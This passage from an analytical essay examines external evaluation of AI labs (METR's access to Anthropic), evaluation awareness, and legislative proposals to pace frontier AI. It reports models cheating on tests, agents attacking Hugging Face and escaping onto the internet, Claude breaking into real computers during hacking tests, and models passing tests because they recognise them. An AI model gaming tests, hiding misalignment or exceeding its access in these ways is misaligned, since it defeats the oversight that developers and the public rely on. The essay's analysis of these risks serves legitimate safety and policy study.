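The study of where misalignment comes from during training could do more than Engels's other two projects at METR to make a slowdown worthwhile. Press accounts don't describe his methods, but one option is to compare copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Researchers would give every copy the same chance to misbehave, such as a test it can pass only by cheating, and find the stage at which the cheating starts. They would then look at what the developer had rewarded just before that stage, and retrain the model without those rewards to see whether the cheating disappears. This kind of work would help developers reduce the new misbehaviour that each round of training introduces, which is e in the earlier formula for how flaws pass between generations.

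Anyone can try this on a small public model, but to try it on the newest Claude or Gemini, a researcher needs saved copies and training records that companies normally keep private.

Judging whether the industry is on course to solve alignment requires assessing several companies together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* already covers four companies over the same four weeks.

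### Inside or outside

A safety team inside a company can fix the problems it finds, while an outside evaluator can only recommend fixes. If the team finds a faulty grader, for example, its members may be able to correct it the same day. The team also knows which experiments failed and which safeguards have been written down but not put into practice.

But insiders can have the information and the authority and still not act. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in May and let hacking tests continue.

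Insiders also need their employer's permission to tell anyone else. The security researcher Carlini explains in *career update* that he left Google DeepMind partly because getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult". He concluded that he could no longer do the work he considered most important. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls senior managers insisting that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon. Google later signed the contract he had fought.

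Preparing for outside evaluation can uncover problems before the evaluator reads anything, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. In July the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computers during hacking tests, and disclosed three. The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's staff noticed them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Without METR's request, the company might have taken much longer to find it.

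Joe Benton argues for outside scrutiny because a company could go through an intelligence explosion, or lose control of its systems, without anyone outside knowing. He points out that the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face because the agents got onto the open internet. If they had tampered only with OpenAI's own servers, no other company would have been there to notice, and self-improvement would also happen on a company's own servers. Benton considers this secrecy unreasonable for a technology that could cause extinction.

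### What Anthropic lets METR see

METR's dealings with Anthropic show how much the terms of access matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal risk report. Engels was not a co-author. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The authors say they made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

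An evaluator who has only a document can find gaps in its argument, but can't easily find a false number. If a company writes that its monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions, the evaluator can ask whether 95% is enough, but needs the test data to check whether the figure is right.

A veto also does some damage when nobody uses it, because the public can't tell whether a company has blocked any reviews. If evaluators wrote ten reviews and the company blocked the two harshest, the public would see only the eight fairly reassuring ones.

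Even reviews done under restrictive terms can have some effect. After criticising the argument in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public version.

The terms for outside evaluators improved in the autumn. On 12 September Dario Amodei promised them lasting access similar to an employee's, and on 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive it. The company says evaluators should hold no shares in the business they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

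In early November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much deeper access than the October review. METR had a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. Unlike in its review of the February report, it could judge the company's conclusion as well as the argument for it. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it publicly disagreed with the company on an important point, because it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

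Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. The redactions in the companion assessment of Anthropic's research speed covered most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for a better approach, in which outside investigators produce new evidence and publish enough of it for readers to form their own opinion. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that they find hard to share privately, and other scientists could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, considers talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims premature because the claims are too vague for anyone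 to verify or disprove.

The November redactions fall well short of her ideal, but Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is serious. A precise account of how AI accelerates AI research would be excellent evidence of how close a self-improvement loop is, but it could also help a competitor start one. Publishing everything would therefore be risky if Engels is right about the danger. Evidence about safeguards and misbehaviour is usually easier to release, so companies have less excuse for withholding it.

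### Whether METR is a real check

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside from an audit.

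Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR relies on an agreement with Anthropic. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could complain but couldn't force Anthropic to restore it.

Gyges is right about authority, but METR's presence may still be useful. The dispute over the early-warning threshold came less than two months after Gyges's article, and a captured evaluator would probably have left it out. But six people can't follow every training run at a frontier lab, so a lot will depend on whether Anthropic's staff bring problems to them.

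More access also makes an evaluator a more attractive target. METR (2026) describes two attacks on its systems this year. In March, thieves stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. An evaluator trusted by four frontier labs needs security close to theirs, which is expensive for a nonprofit.

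### When a model recognises the test

Good access doesn't help much if the models behave well only when they think someone is watching. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher who was an early developer of the Lean theorem prover, makes this the main objection to relying on evaluation. The researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would act if people couldn't stop them, and that developers will build tests for misalignment on which scores will improve as they do on any other benchmark.

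You learn almost nothing from a test if a misaligned model can recognise it and pass almost as often as an aligned one. Suppose, for illustration, you think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and an aligned model would pass 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only half the time, a pass should lower your estimate to about 11%. If it would recognise the test and pass 98% of the time, a pass should lower your estimate only to about 19.8%.

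Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its August assessment that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better in replays of the UK hacking test because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

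The researcher goes further than Engels and guesses that a model that realises nobody can constrain it might industrialise the planet until people can't live on it. The researcher also suspects that today's models are already near the level of capability at which evidence of good behaviour stops being trustworthy. Handing alignment research to AI wouldn't solve this, because models may be close to biasing their advice.

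The objection is strong against staged temptations but weaker against some other evidence. Nobody staged the attack on Hugging Face to see whether agents would attack a company, and the transcripts contained the agents' reasoning. Researchers can also study copies of a model from early in training, before it has learned to recognise tests, and suppress the internal patterns linked to that recognition in later copies. Engels's plan to trace misalignment through training fits this approach well, but it could still miss a goal that appears only late in training, in a model that hides it.

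If the researcher is even partly right, the timing of a slowdown matters a great deal. Researchers would learn more from a year of studying models they can still catch misbehaving than from a year of studying models that pass every test. Companies that plan to race now and slow down when things look dangerous would be slowing down when they would learn the least from the extra time.

### What each pacing proposal would slow

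Cotra notes that after this year's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model's successful attempts.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to do more. IT之家 reports that he wanted independent evaluators to have access to frontier systems, leading companies to coordinate with governments, and wider international cooperation to follow. He saw the need as urgent, warning that AI could "take over" the internet within months, according to the headline of Leeman (2026), *Anthropic CEO Declares ‘We Must Slow the Pace’ of AI Advancements*. In 刘's milder version, swarms of agents might take over much of the complex work done online within six to twelve months.

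Sam Altman and Elon Musk, two of his biggest competitors, publicly said he was right. Demis Hassabis also backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). All three endorsed a general idea without committing to a particular rule.

Amodei became more specific in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI #197* as a five-part vision for legislation. The essay proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and government power to block risky training. It also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

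On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, the pieces of words that models read, it is

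perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10. At one in five, it has a perplexity of 5, and lower is better.

| Proposal | What it would slow | Who or what would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, employees' letter, July | Automated AI development | Tools that an international effort would create |
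| Amodei, September | Frontier development in general | Evaluators inside companies, with government coordination |
| Amodei, November | Risky training runs, and the use of new models to build their successors | Outside testers, embedded evaluators and government |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Progress past agreed limits | Evidence of safeguards, with perplexity as a possible yardstick |

Perplexity is easy to calculate and leaves little room for dispute, but it's a poor measure of danger. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Engels's problem could get worse if companies trained models less on predicting text and more with reinforcement learning, which can teach them to fake results, as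 OpenAI's agents learned to cheat.

### Objections to slowing down

People who want faster development say that more capable AI would improve medicine, science and productivity, and that early limits would deprive the world of those gains. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean roughly 600,000 more deaths. But if the delay lowered the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, which would make it well worthwhile. If it didn't lower the risk, there would be no such benefit to offset the 600,000 deaths.

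The size of the loss also depends on how quickly people adopt AI. If Narayanan is right that clinical trials and slow organisations are the main bottleneck in medicine, hospitals could spend years learning to use existing models and would lose little from a short delay to the next one.

Less careful rivals are a harder problem. A company that is six months ahead and waits 75 days before using each new model to build its successor would lose five months of its lead after two waits, and a third would put it behind. One company can therefore slow down briefly on its own, but a long slowdown has to cover its competitors too, including those in other countries. A US law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without slowing a Chinese lab. Amodei's call for international cooperation addresses this, but it is the part a company can do least to bring about.

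Rules can also entrench the companies that help write them. According to Axios, David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The details of the rules matter more than that label. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that a leaked Anthropic draft bill was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He worries about AI at least as much as Engels does, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as a defence of unlimited development.

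### Which proposals would do more than delay

A fixed wait mostly delays the problem. Suppose alignment research needs six more years to make a self-improvement loop safe, and companies would otherwise start the loop in three years. Four waits of 75 days would add 300 days, so the loop would start after about 3.8 years, more than two years too early. A rule that forbade the loop until a company had shown it to be safe would stay in force for all six years. Companies also keep accumulating chips during a wait, and could use them to catch up quickly once it ended.

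Still, Amodei's wait comes at the right moment, just before a new model starts work on its successor. It would be much more useful if evaluators could examine the model during those 60 to 90 days and extend the wait when they found something wrong. Government power to block risky training could make that possible, if officials acted on the evaluators' evidence.

Altman and Brockman's plan would require companies to show adequate safeguards before going further, which a fixed wait would not. But if the companies decide what counts as adequate, they will face the same commercial pressure that Engels blames for the current race. Anthropic writes its own thresholds today, and its August risk report lists a change to its threshold for automated AI research.

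No regulator could take over that job yet either, because the shared technical standards Cotra wants don't exist. Engels's work on the sources of misalignment and the adequacy of safeguards could help create them, so it does more than supplement pacing. Without that work, a government inspector in 2028 might have the legal power to stop a training run but no good way to tell whether they should.
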